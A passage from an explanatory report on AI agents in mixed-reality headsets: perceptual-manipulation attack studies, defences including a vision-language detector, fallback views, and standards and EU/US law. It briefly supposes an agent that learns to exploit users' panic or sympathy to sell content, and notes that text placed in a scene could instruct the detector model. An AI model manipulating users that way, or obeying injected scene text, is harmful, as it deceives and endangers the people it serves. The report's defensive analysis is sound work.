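The evidence on how people react to false perceptions comes from a few small experiments. In 2023, Cheng and colleagues manipulated what 21 people saw and heard in mixed reality, and their awareness of their surroundings, while they did simple tasks. According to *Is It Real?* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), people reacted more slowly and blamed the odd events on faults in the system. A slow reaction is dangerous near traffic, and someone who thinks the headset has a glitch will probably wait for it to pass instead of taking the headset off.

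Wang and colleagues studied what happens when people cannot tell virtual objects from real ones. They asked 12 researchers in security and mixed reality to invent attacks. The 36 resulting scenarios fell into four types, and the team built one attack of each type for the Apple Vision Pro.

| Type of attack | Example from the workshops | Aim of the attack in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a real object | A virtual LEGO brick opens an advertisement when the user grasps it | Advertising revenue |
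| Adds an object that has no real counterpart | A false sign sends walkers towards danger | Changing where the user walks |
| Makes a real object look like something else | A rubbish bin looks like a flower pot, so the user doesn't empty it | Disrupting a task |
| Changes a real object's apparent qualities | A virtual stain makes a product less appealing | Biasing a purchase |

The researchers tried the attacks on 26 people using apps that appeared to help with building, walking, tidying and shopping. Each attack changed the behaviour of 85% to 100% of participants. The most successful attacks were also the hardest to detect, judging by participants' ratings. No participant suggested that an attacker might have caused anything strange they had seen.

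People responded to virtual objects even when they recognised them as virtual. In the walking task, 88% went around obstacles they knew were virtual. This may have been habit or ordinary caution, since a detour takes little effort and a collision might hurt. Whatever the reason, an attacker can steer people with obstacles they know are virtual. The Human Joystick experiment also moved people, but without their noticing. In the shopping task, people who had identified the virtual additions to a product still used them in deciding what to buy.

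Users can also mistake virtual objects for real ones when there is no attacker. Wang and colleagues cite one VR experiment in which 20% of participants sat on a virtual chair without checking that there was a real one, and another study in which people remembered or judged about 20% of virtual items as real. The researchers expect this confusion to grow as graphics improve.

Timing can mislead people too. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CAESAR*, built a mixed-reality training exercise in which a team searches for hostages, avoids hazards and fights computer-controlled enemies. The platform can interfere with the exercise in four ways:

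- It can degrade the display, for example by lowering the frame rate or making the scene drift.
- It can give false information about a hazard, or show the hazard beside its true position.
- It can record where users look and how they move their heads.
- It can disrupt the network and computing on which a shared scene depends.

Zhu and colleagues tested the first kind of interference in a controlled study with 22 people by adding a delay between users' actions and the display's response. The delay measurably affected both performance and behaviour. The study did not examine the other three kinds in the same depth. The platform can produce them, but that does not show how much harm they do.

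An overloaded network can cause the same delay as an attacker, with the same effect on the user. The headset can respond to both by monitoring the delay itself. In a team exercise, the headset should also compare what different people see, because a rescuer who sees a hazard half a metre from its true position may call a colleague into it.

### What 26 people can show

Experiments of this size can show that a large effect exists, but they estimate its size only roughly. If an attack worked on 22 of 26 people (85%), the true rate among similar people could be from about 66% to 94% (95% confidence interval). If it worked on all 26, the true rate is probably above 89%. Even a 66% success rate is high enough to justify a defence.

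None of the 26 participants suspected an attack, but by the same calculation as for clean test sessions, that result is compatible with a true rate of suspicion of up to about 11%. The laboratory may also have made people less suspicious, because they were using a researcher's headset and app and could reasonably assume that anything odd was a bug or part of the study. Someone whose own glasses start behaving strangely in a shop might be more suspicious, or might be too busy to think about it.

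Small studies cannot reliably rule out effects. An experiment in which 22 people each try a task with and without interference has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.6 standard deviations, and will often miss a smaller one. A delay too small to detect in 22 volunteers could still cause falls among a million users. These experiments also don't show how common attacks are, because the researchers carried out all the attacks themselves.

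### What each defence can stop

*Detecting Visual Information Manipulation Attacks in Augmented Reality* (Xiu and Gorlatova, 2025) gives examples of how little an attacker has to change. A virtual stroke turns the 3 on a motorway exit sign into an 8. The warning on a food label changes from "traces of nuts" to "traces of milk". An arrow beside a hospital sign points left when the emergency room is on the right. Each of the main defences would stop some but not all of these changes.

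| Defence | What it can stop | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on virtual objects | Users mistaking a virtual arrow for a real one | Users who see the mark and follow the arrow anyway, and doctored real signs |
| Rules on what may cover real objects | A virtual object that hides a warning | An arrow that covers nothing |
| Permissions for each object | A package that edits or deletes another component's objects | False content in the package's own objects |
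| Provenance records | Uncertainty about which component placed or changed an object | Whether the content is true |
| Detection by an AI model | Some changes of meaning | Changes it misjudges, and harm that happens before it answers |

**Marks.** The limiter should mark only virtual things that people could take for real, such as furniture, signs, animals and other people. Marking everything would clutter the view, and a floating menu doesn't need a mark. As with sponsored objects, the limiter should add the mark itself, and add it last so that nothing can cover it.

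A mark that sometimes fails may be worse than none, because users will come to treat unmarked objects as real. The Dutch authority found a similar problem with the recording lights on camera glasses. Manufacturers said that the glasses could not record with the light covered, but five of the six pairs kept recording, so passers-by who trusted the light would have been wrong. The Vision Pro results also suggest that even a perfect mark has limited effect, since people walked around obstacles they knew were virtual. Marks work best for questions of fact, such as whether a chair will hold someone's weight.

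**Rules on covering.** The display limiter Arya can already make a virtual object transparent when it covers an exit sign. Xiu and Gorlatova point out that such systems are built on the assumption that the danger comes from hiding real objects. The altered exit number hides almost nothing, and the false arrow hides nothing. A designer could add a cruder rule barring applications from placing text, arrows or symbols on or near a real safety sign. This would block the arrow but also helpful translations of the sign, which the headset could instead display in a fixed panel away from it.

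**Permissions.** In the HoloLens demonstration, a request for one sphere could cause everything else in the scene to be deleted. If only an object's owner could change it, the deletion would fail. The agent's inputs also need protection. XR-Objects sent its model a picture of the scene that included the virtual objects, so one package's virtual content could influence what the model reported about a real drink. Sending the camera image without the virtual objects would prevent this, although a sticker on the bottle could still influence the model.

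**Provenance records.** A provenance record lists which component created each object and which ones have changed it since. The operating system can use it to apply marks, enforce ownership and remove everything that a bad package has added, and investigators can use it after an incident. The record does not show whether a sign is true or false. Users in these experiments blamed the headset for strange events, so users may report an attack as a glitch. The developer should therefore check the record whenever several users report the same glitch.

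Besides provenance, Wang and colleagues recommend educating users and what they call interaction gating. The false LEGO brick suggests one form of gating, in which touching an object is never enough to open a link, buy something or share data. Those actions should require deliberate confirmation in a system window that looks the same in every application. Education may help people recognise an attack, but it can't be the main defence when people act on things they already know to be virtual.

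### Detection by a vision-language model

Only the last defence in the table tries to judge meaning. Xiu and Gorlatova's system, VIM-Sense, uses a vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input. It works in four steps:

1. The software takes two images of the same moment, the plain camera view and the view with virtual content added.
2. Text-recognition software reads any words in each.
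3. The model receives both images and both sets of words. It describes the real scene, then the virtual content, and then what the virtual content changes.
4. It ends with yes or no, depending on whether the change could cause misunderstanding, distraction or harm.

The researchers tested VIM-Sense on 452 pairs of short videos from 202 scenes. The virtual content was an attack in 241 pairs and harmless in the other 211. With GPT-4o, VIM-Sense classified 88.94% of the pairs correctly. It did best on replaced words and phrases (95%) and worst on misleading symbols or objects added to the scene (77%).

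Most of this performance came from making the model reason in steps. When the prompt simply asked whether anything in the scene was manipulative, accuracy fell to 62.83%. Leaving out the text recognition lowered it only to 86.95%. Accuracy also depended on the model, with Gemini 1.5 Pro reaching 75% and a small open model reaching 54.65%, little better than guessing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so a current model would probably score higher.

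VIM-Sense took about seven seconds to answer, both on the recorded videos and in 30 trials with a phone. Someone walking at an ordinary pace covers about nine metres in that time. The system could check a food label before the user eats, but it is too slow to check an arrow at the top of a staircase. It also sends images of the user's surroundings to a remote server. Because the model reads the words in the scene, an attacker might be able to place text there that instructs the detector, as with the stickers used against the Ray-Ban glasses. The tests on the videos did not cover this.

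### How many alarms would be real

An accuracy of 89% sounds high, but more than half of the test videos contained attacks. In daily use nearly all virtual content will be harmless, and what matters then is how often harmless content sets off the alarm. VIM-Sense caught 215 of the 241 attacks, or 89.2%, and wrongly flagged 24 of the 211 harmless videos, or 11.4%. If a share *p* of new virtual content is an attack, the share of alarms that are real is

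0.892*p* / (0.892*p* + 0.114(1 − *p*))

| How common attacks are | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|
| As in the test videos (53%) | 90% |
| 1 in 10 | 47% |
| 1 in 100 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.08% |

Suppose one new virtual object in 1,000 is an attack, which is probably far higher than the rate in ordinary use. Out of 100,000 objects, 100 would be attacks. The detector would catch 89 of them and raise about 11,400 false alarms. A user who sees 60 new objects an hour would get about seven false alarms an hour and, on average, one correct alarm every 19 hours or so, so most people would soon turn the warnings off.

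For at least half of the alarms to be real at that rate of attack, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless object in 1,100. Its false-alarm rate would have to fall by a factor of more than 120. A better model will help, but raising accuracy from 89% to 95% would not be nearly enough.

The false-alarm rate may be lower than 11.4% in practice, because the researchers deliberately made many of the harmless videos resemble attacks, for example by placing text in the same style over the same label. Everyday content would usually be easier to classify, so a developer should measure the rate again with ordinary content from the product. However, a real attacker would try to evade this detector, which the researchers did not do when they designed their attacks.

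Making the detector more suspicious does not solve the problem. When the prompt described the user as easy to fool, VIM-Sense caught 228 attacks instead of 215 but wrongly flagged 125 of the harmless videos, well over half. That sensitivity could suit a narrow use such as reading medicine labels, where there are few checks and a missed attack is serious.

The headset's response to an alarm should depend on how often alarms are false. At seven false alarms an hour, a warning that stops the user each time is unbearable. Briefly fading the suspicious object so that the user can see what is behind it disrupts the user much less when the alarm is false, and still exposes the altered exit number when the attack is real. The designer can also reduce the amount of checking by limiting it to virtual content near signs, labels, stairs and roads, where attacks would do the most harm.

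### A view that always shows the real room

No combination of these defences will catch every error or attack, so the user needs a view of the real room that works whatever the agent, the application and the detector are doing. Glasses with transparent lenses provide this when the display is switched off, while a headset with passthrough video has to show the live camera image with nothing added.

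The system software must produce this view itself, because users cannot tell by looking whether what they see is live. In Wang and colleagues' SwitchAR experiment with 20 people, the headset secretly replaced the passthrough video with a 3D reconstruction of the same surroundings. Nobody mentioned the change unprompted. A reconstruction made five minutes earlier would not show a child who has since walked in, or a chair that someone has moved.

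The fallback also has to ignore any changes an application has made to the passthrough picture. Zhu and colleagues' platform could alter the picture's brightness and edge colours through ordinary software interfaces that need no special access. When the fallback starts, the headset should restore standard settings, remove every virtual object, and silence the agent's speech. Otherwise the agent may still direct the user to a door that isn't there, even while they are looking at the real room.

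A physical button is the best way for the user to call up the view, because no virtual object can cover or imitate it. The Vision Pro's dial already works like this. The stop gesture and the word "stop" should also bring up the view, but they depend on cameras, microphones and recognition software, any of which may have failed.

Users who suspect nothing will not press a button to see the real room, so the headset also needs to show it automatically. Fixed software can do this when the application stops responding, when tracking jumps, when the delay between movement and display passes a set limit, or when the user leaves the cleared floor. It can detect all of these without judging what any content means. In mixed reality, the headset could also briefly hide virtual objects when the user starts to sit down or approaches stairs. A user about to sit on a virtual armchair would then see bare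 floor.

Testing should cover the failures the fallback exists for. Engineers can crash the application, cut the network connection, freeze the agent in mid-sentence and fill the view with an opaque object, then measure how long the real room takes to appear. A fifth of a second is a reasonable first target for the delay, because a walking user covers about 25 cm in that time. To test the button, engineers can show volunteers a mixture of real and virtual chairs and ask them to point to one they would sit on. The number who choose a virtual chair without checking indicates how much the design still relies on the automatic triggers.

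If a passthrough headset's battery, screen or cameras stop working, the user sees nothing, and software cannot repair this. A visor that flips up, or a gap below the screen that shows the floor, works without power. Headsets should be required to have one of these if the user will be standing or walking.

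## Check the design against standards and law

Most of the protections described so far are design choices, but some are also legal duties. Technical standards are normally voluntary, although a buyer can insist on one and a court may treat it as evidence of good practice. App stores bind developers by contract. Laws bind only the people they cover, and the EU's AI Act mostly covers providers, who develop an AI system and put it on the market under their own name, and deployers, who use one professionally. The company that makes the ghost story is its provider, an amusement park that runs it for visitors is a deployer, and a player at home is neither.

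### What the headset standard leaves out

*Virtual Reality, Augmented Reality and Mixed Reality Technology Equipment* (2023), or UL 8400, is a safety standard for the US and Canada. The current edition dates from 2025. It applies to headsets, smart glasses, handheld devices and interactive simulators, and covers flicker, heat reaching the eye, skin reactions, strain on the body and, "to some extent", how much of the view a device blocks. It is also meant to reduce visually induced motion sickness as far as practicable. According to UL Standards & Engagement, impact tests check whether a device that falls or hits something exposes hazardous parts or throws off fragments. Another standard, UL 62368-1, covers electric shock, fire and burns.

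The scope statement excludes three groups of effects:

- "psychological effects, such as modification of phobias and enhancement or repression of emotions"
- changes to eyesight that arise in the nervous system, for instance in depth perception or sharpness
- "vestibular disturbances, such as nausea and vomiting"

The first exclusion covers the spider therapy and every effect the ghost story is meant to have. A headset can therefore fully comply with UL 8400 while an agent uses it to terrify someone. The third exclusion seems at odds with the aim of reducing motion sickness. The standard probably covers equipment problems that contribute to sickness, such as a poor display, without guaranteeing anything about the symptoms. A laboratory also certifies the equipment before the agent writes any scenes.

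At a drafting meeting in July 2020, staff of the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) asked for protections that depend on software, including warnings that users must acknowledge, on-screen prompts to take breaks, and minimum requirements for parental controls. *Log of Meeting* (Thomas and Harsanyi, 2020) also records a request for rules against collisions, such as virtual boundaries in VR and limits in AR on how opaque virtual objects may be while the user is moving. These requests were not binding, so a buyer who cares about these features should ask the manufacturer which clause of the standard's current edition covers each one.

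### Standards for use, ergonomics and ethics

*Computer graphics, image processing and environmental data representation* (ISO/IEC 5927, 2024) is a guide to health and safety in AR and VR. It focuses on the workplace but also includes advice for consumers. It covers equipment setup, how long people stay immersed, and vection (the illusion of self-motion). It does not address haptics or smell, and the 2023 draft also excluded sound.

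The draft may not give employers a single maximum number of minutes. It has a clause on the factors that matter "when determining immersion time by industry and sector", which suggests that each organisation has to work out its own limit. Its introduction contrasts training in a call centre with training at height on a building site. The draft also includes an incident report form. A company testing the ghost story could adapt the form by adding a line for what the agent was doing at the time.

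*Augmented and virtual reality safety*, an article from ISO/IEC JTC 1, the committee behind the standard, lists slower reactions, fatigue, nausea and insomnia among the possible after-effects and warns that long use can impair people's ability to drive or operate heavy machinery. An employer who schedules VR training just before a forklift shift should take that warning seriously, even though the standard is only guidance.

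Part 820 of ISO's *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2024), a current standard in its first edition, gives guidance on immersive environments, including those in which an avatar represents the user. It covers only how the technology interacts with users, and its intended readers include designers, engineers and regulators. It is a sensible reference for menus, gestures and avatars, but guidance of this kind doesn't set a pass mark for testing an agent.

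The engineering association IEEE has a standard on reducing sickness in headset-based VR, numbered 3079-2020, and a project on the ethical assessment of XR, numbered P7030. The P marks a draft project, so a company cannot claim to comply with P7030. Anyone writing either number into a contract should first check it in IEEE's catalogue, because the association retires old standards and sometimes closes projects without publishing a standard.

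### What the app stores ask

App-store rules can cover content that an equipment standard does not, but they differ a good deal between companies. The following comparison describes Meta's, Apple's and Google's rules in 2025. Companies can change their rules at any time, so a developer should check them again before each release.

Apple's interface guidelines advised against sustained camera oscillation near 0.2 hertz, a frequency that Kennedy and colleagues had linked to sickness in flight simulators. Apple also had developers declare whether an app contained a lot of motion, and showed the answer in its store. Meta's store rated apps as comfortable, moderate or intense. Both labels depend on the developer knowing how the camera will move. If an agent invents the rides, the label should describe the worst ride the limiter allows.

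Apple kept boundaries under the operating system's control, and users cannot adjust the automatic fade to the real room. Meta let mixed-reality apps hide the boundary while passthrough video was showing. That is reasonable for a board game on a real table, but an agent that can cover the floor with virtual objects should not also be able to hide the boundary.

Google Play required apps that generate content with AI to let users report offensive output within the app. Apple's review rules required apps to get permission before sharing personal data with another company's AI. Neither rule limits what a generated scene may do to the user's body, since the first works after the user has seen the content and the second concerns where data goes.

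### The EU's ban on manipulation, element by element

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act bans some manipulative AI outright. Four conditions must hold together:

1. Someone puts an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These have the aim or effect of materially distorting behaviour. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
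4. This causes significant harm to someone, or is reasonably likely to.

There must also be a plausible causal link between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm. The main guide to these terms is the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025). The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

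Subliminal techniques influence people without their awareness, through images shown too briefly to notice, masked sounds or faint touches. Redirected walking seems to fit this description when it stays below the detection threshold. Purposefully manipulative techniques undermine free choice. The European Commission's examples include background sounds or images that raise anxiety. Deceptive techniques present false or misleading information, as when a chatbot imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam.

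Nobody has to intend the manipulation, so if the ghost-story agent learns from its rewards that a begging child sells more chapters, the company can't defend itself by saying that no employee wrote the begging. However, the Commission would generally not treat accidental falsehoods as deceptive techniques if the provider has warned users and built in safeguards, and if the system is not meant for or used in sensitive contexts such as health. The camera glasses that invented an ambulance are a borderline case because the tester had asked for advice on resuscitation.

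When judging whether manipulation has distorted behaviour, authorities normally consider how an average member of the affected group would react. If the manipulation is tailored to one person, as it could be with an agent that adapts to each user, they may consider that person's reaction instead.

This condition fits purchases better than bodily movements, because a user makes no decision when an electric current closes their hand. The Commission's explanation is broader than the article's wording, as it also covers causing someone "to behave in a way" they otherwise would not have. It is therefore uncertain whether the ban covers an agent that moves a limb directly.

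**Significant harm** may be physical, psychological or financial. The Commission considers its severity, scale and duration, whether it is reversible, how it combines with other harms and how vulnerable the affected people are. Bruises and temporary discomfort do not normally count as significant.

Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation. The ban applies only where there is also distorted behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require an impaired ability to make an informed decision. The Commission gives the example of an AI toy that rewards children for increasingly risky challenges, such as climbing furniture. A virtual companion could do the same. Loneliness alone does not count as a vulnerability here, though exploiting it may still fall under Article 5(1)(a).

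*Recital 29*, an explanatory paragraph of the Act that the European Commission reproduces in its online guide, names virtual reality and machine-brain interfaces as technologies that could facilitate manipulation because they give "a higher degree of control" over what people perceive. A recital helps courts interpret a law but creates no duties, so the threshold for harm is no lower in VR than on a phone. The same recital protects lawful medical treatment and ordinary advertising that complies with the law.

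A company that breaks the ban faces a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission wants authorities to interpret the ban narrowly because the penalties are severe. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also concludes that the ban's conditions set a high threshold and include some highly subjective elements.

### Two cases

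In the first case, an adult chooses the ghost story, tries the sample and agrees to level 4. In the second, the agent waits until the user panics, then brings a ghost closer until the user buys a torch.

| Condition | Frightening scene the user chose | Selling through panic |
|---|---|---|
| On the EU market | Yes | Yes |
| Banned type of technique | Probably not, because the user knows the methods and accepted them | Yes, the agent exploits fear to get a sale |
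| Distorted decision | None that is obvious | Yes, the purchase |
| Significant harm | Not usually | Depends on the cost and on what the panic does |
| Does the ban apply? | No | Only if the harm is significant |

In the first case, the ban would probably not apply even if the harm were serious. A user who jumps back from a ghost and breaks a wrist has suffered significant harm, but not because someone manipulated the user's decision. Product-safety and liability law deal with that injury.

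The answer changes if the agent secretly exceeds the level the user accepted, for instance by playing barely audible sounds that keep them too anxious to stop. The user has not agreed to this technique, and it affects their decision to continue. The outcome then depends on how serious the harm is. An unpleasant evening would probably not be enough, but trauma that lasts for months could be.

In the second case, suppose the torch costs €4 and the fright is over within a minute. The sale meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. Even a million such sales, worth €4 million in total, do not seem to be enough. The Commission lists the number of people affected among its factors, but it also requires the effects on individuals to be "material and significant in each case".

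If the agent instead sells one user €6,000 of extra chapters over a winter, and the user falls behind on rent, the harm is probably significant. It could also be significant if the staged panic leaves someone unable to sleep for weeks. The software and the sales tactic might be the same in all these examples. A designer therefore cannot know in advance that an agent that uses panic to sell is legal under Article 5, because that depends on who buys from it.

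The cheap torch is still likely to be illegal in the EU. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive practices that are likely to make an average consumer buy something they otherwise would not have bought. This older law is stricter on selling in a headset because, as the European Commission points out, consumer law has no threshold of significant harm.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

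The EU amended the AI Act in the summer of 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. It delayed many duties for high-risk systems but left most disclosure duties on schedule. The law firm Cooley gives these dates:

| Applies from | Duty or ban |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The bans on manipulation and on most emotion recognition at work and in education |
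| 2 August 2026 | Telling people they are dealing with AI, giving notice of emotion recognition, labelling deepfakes, and machine-readable marking for new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for systems already on the market before August, and new bans on sexual content |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI that acts as a safety component in regulated products such as medical devices and toys |

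The Slovenian regulator AKOS says the extra months for older systems applied only to marking generated content. An older XR assistant has therefore had to identify itself as AI since August. Breaching these transparency duties can lead to fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026).

The new bans cover AI that produces child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual material of an identifiable person without their explicit consent. A provider can break the second ban without offering the system for that purpose, if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such output without significant technical changes and the provider has not built in adequate safeguards. This matters for any headset agent that can make an avatar from a photograph. The ban may not help a user if an agent forces their cartoon avatar into a sexual act, because the material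 has to be realistic and the person identifiable.

### When a ghost has to admit that it is software

Under Article 50(1), providers must ensure that their systems inform people, by the time of the first interaction, that they are interacting with AI, unless this is obvious. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) lists AI avatars in virtual reality among the systems covered.

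In the Commission's examples, characters in a single-player game are exempt if it is clear that no other person can take part and if their AI nature is obvious to every user, including vulnerable ones. Realistic human avatars or voices in immersive environments are not exempt where users may find it hard to distinguish AI from people. In the ghost story, it might be obvious that a transparent ghost with a hollow voice is AI, but less so for a lost child who speaks naturally, especially once the company adds a two-player mode. Announcing the AI at the start is so easy that relying on the exemption makes no sense.

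One prominent notice usually satisfies the duty, but the Commission expects periodic reminders in sustained interactions in sensitive or immersive contexts, and where users may become attached to a companion. A line in the terms and conditions, a distinctive sound on its own, or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. The system must also disclose its nature when someone asks. If a player asks the child character "Are you real?", it cannot stay in character and say yes. The designer can route such questions, like emergency phrases, to fixed wording outside the story.

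Agents that act on a user's behalf, such as an avatar that attends a meeting while its owner is away, must disclose that they are artificial and whom they represent. The requirements are much less clear when the owner is present and software rewrites their words, as in ProxyMe. The Commission excludes AI output that a person has properly reviewed and sent, which is another reason to let users approve changed wording before the avatar speaks it.

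Article 50(2) requires generated content to carry marks that software can read. The Commission treats virtual, augmented and mixed reality as video for this purpose, but it doesn't require marks on the underlying 3D meshes. Live content that nobody records, stores or passes on may also be exempt if marking is technically infeasible and users know that the content comes from AI. If a player saves a clip of the ghost, the exemption no longer applies to it. Audit logs that store video could also void the exemption, so a company that wants to rely on it should log events and object positions instead.

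None of this provides a visible mark on a virtual chair. A machine-readable mark can help someone trace a recording later, but it doesn't warn a person who is about to sit down that the chair isn't real.

### Reading emotions

The AI Act defines emotion recognition as inferring people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Deployers must tell everyone exposed to such a system that it is operating. For example, the European Commission suggests showing a message before a computer game starts if the game records the player's face to capture emotions. All permitted emotion recognition also counts as high-risk, so it will face stricter requirements once they take effect.

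This definition probably covers an agent that works out a player's fear from their sweat and voice, but not a limiter that pauses the story whenever the heart rate passes a fixed number, because the Act excludes simple rule-based software from its definition of AI. Keeping heart-rate data away from the agent therefore has a legal advantage as well as a safety one.

The Act bans emotion recognition at work and in education except for medical or safety reasons. A VR course that infers trainees' stress levels to grade them would now be illegal in the EU, even with their signed consent. There is a good argument that the safety exception would cover a course that used the same stress reading only to stop a session before someone fainted.

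### Muscle stimulation and product law

Whether an electrical muscle stimulator is a medical device depends on where it is sold. In the EU, it depends mainly on the manufacturer's intended purpose. A suit sold to help patients recover movement after a stroke is a medical device, while the same electrodes in a game may not be. US law is broader because it includes products intended to affect the structure or any function of the body. The FDA regulates electrical muscle stimulators as devices, including those sold for muscle toning, so a company planning a US game that uses one should consult the FDA before selling it.

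EU medical-device rules might cover balance stimulation even when it has no medical purpose, because they extend to equipment that sends current through the skull to modify brain activity. Balance stimulation applies current behind the ears, where it acts on the balance organs and their nerves, and it is debatable whether the rules cover that. A manufacturer should get an answer from a regulator instead of assuming that a device sold as a game is exempt.

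If the stimulator is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, high-risk duties will also apply from August 2028 to an AI system that controls it as a safety component. Until then, medical-device law still requires the manufacturer to manage the risks of the whole product, including its software.

Products that are not medical devices still have to be safe. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation requires manufacturers to consider a product's learning and predictive functions where relevant. If an agent decides when the vest fires, testing only the vest's electronics doesn't meet that duty. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, due to apply to products sold from 9 December 2026, covers software and allows claims for medically recognised psychological injury, one of the harms UL 8400 leaves out. But people can claim only after they have been injured, and they generally have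 to prove the defect and its connection to the injury.

### United States consumer law

The US has no federal equivalent of Article 5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer law, can act against deceptive or unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

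This test would give a different result for the €4 torch. Under the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, a small harm to a large number of people can be substantial, so a million forced sales could count together. The FTC would still have to show that players could not reasonably have avoided paying. Evidence that the exit was behind the ghost, or that the stop gesture didn't work while the offer was open, would help its case.

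Companies must report to the CPSC within 24 hours of learning that a product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard. If several users fall because an agent keeps placing virtual chairs on bare floor, the company still needs to consider reporting it, even if a software update fixes the problem.

### What no instrument limits

The table compares the agent's control channels with the rules that address them specifically. General safety, consumer and liability law could apply to every channel if someone gets hurt or cheated. The AI Act's ban could also apply wherever manipulation leads to significant harm.

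| Channel and action | UL 8400 | ISO/IEC 5927 | Other specific rules | No specific limit on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint: moves the camera | Motion sickness, but not nausea | Guidance on vection | Store labels | The speed and length of a ride an agent invents |
| Viewpoint: steers walking unnoticed | – | Guidance on users' movement | – | How far the steering may take someone |
| Avatar: moves its limbs | – | A clause on harassment | – | Taking control and giving it back |
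| Avatar: speaks | – | – | AI disclosure | Rewriting the words of a user who is present |
| Objects: adds or hides them | Blocked view, to some extent | Guidance on clear space | Machine-readable marking, with an exemption for live scenes | Visible marks, and virtual seats with nothing underneath |
| Sound | – | Out of scope | WHO and ITU sound doses | Sudden loud noises |
| Touch | Skin reactions | Out of scope | Rules on shock and burns | Strong pulses without warning |
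| Muscle stimulation | – | Out of scope | Medical-device law, where it applies | Where the limb goes, in a game outside that law |
| Balance stimulation | Excludes vestibular disturbances | Out of scope | Possibly medical-device law | Sway after the current stops |
| Several channels: raises fear | Excludes effects on emotions | Guidance on immersion time | Notice of emotion recognition | How frightening the scene gets, and how quickly |

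Most of the gaps concern actions that are harmless in small amounts. A hidden shift of 5 cm or a mild fright needs no regulation, but nobody has defined how much of either is too much. Existing rules cover equipment, disclosure and sales better than they cover an agent that gradually increases something the user has already accepted.

### Whether new rules are needed

Supporters of new rules can point out that general laws mostly apply after an injury, and that an injury to someone wearing a headset leaves little evidence. A user who trips may never learn that the agent had moved the virtual world by a metre. Unless the law requires a log, the company may have nothing to hand over, and other companies cannot learn from the accident. The Human Joystick experiment also undermines the usual assumption that customers will notice a dangerous product and complain. A company that adds a limiter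 and a calmer story may lose players to one that doesn't, so voluntary standards could reward the less careful company.

The case for relying on existing law is strongest for manipulation. EU consumer law already covers the €4 torch, the Digital Services Act restricts deceptive interfaces on online platforms, and data-protection law requires fair use of body signals. An additional ban on manipulation in XR would overlap with all three and might add little beyond disputes about which law applies.

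The 20 cm limit on hidden drift and the cap at fear level 6 are guesses to be tested, so it is also too early for a legislature to fix them in law. The EU's recent experience is a warning. It had to delay its high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were not ready.

A law could address both the strongest objection in these arguments, which is to fixed numbers, and the strongest need, which is for limits that somebody can test. It could require any agent that controls a headset's view, touch or movement to have a limiter the agent cannot change, a stop control that works without the agent, and a record of what the agent did before an injury. The thresholds could be left to a standard that experts revise as evidence arrives. UL 8400 would be a natural place for the limiter and stop control requirements, since a laboratory can crash an application, press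 the stop button and time how long the real room takes to appear. Limits on fear would need a separate standard, because the people who test batteries and lenses are not the right people to decide how much an agent may frighten a user.
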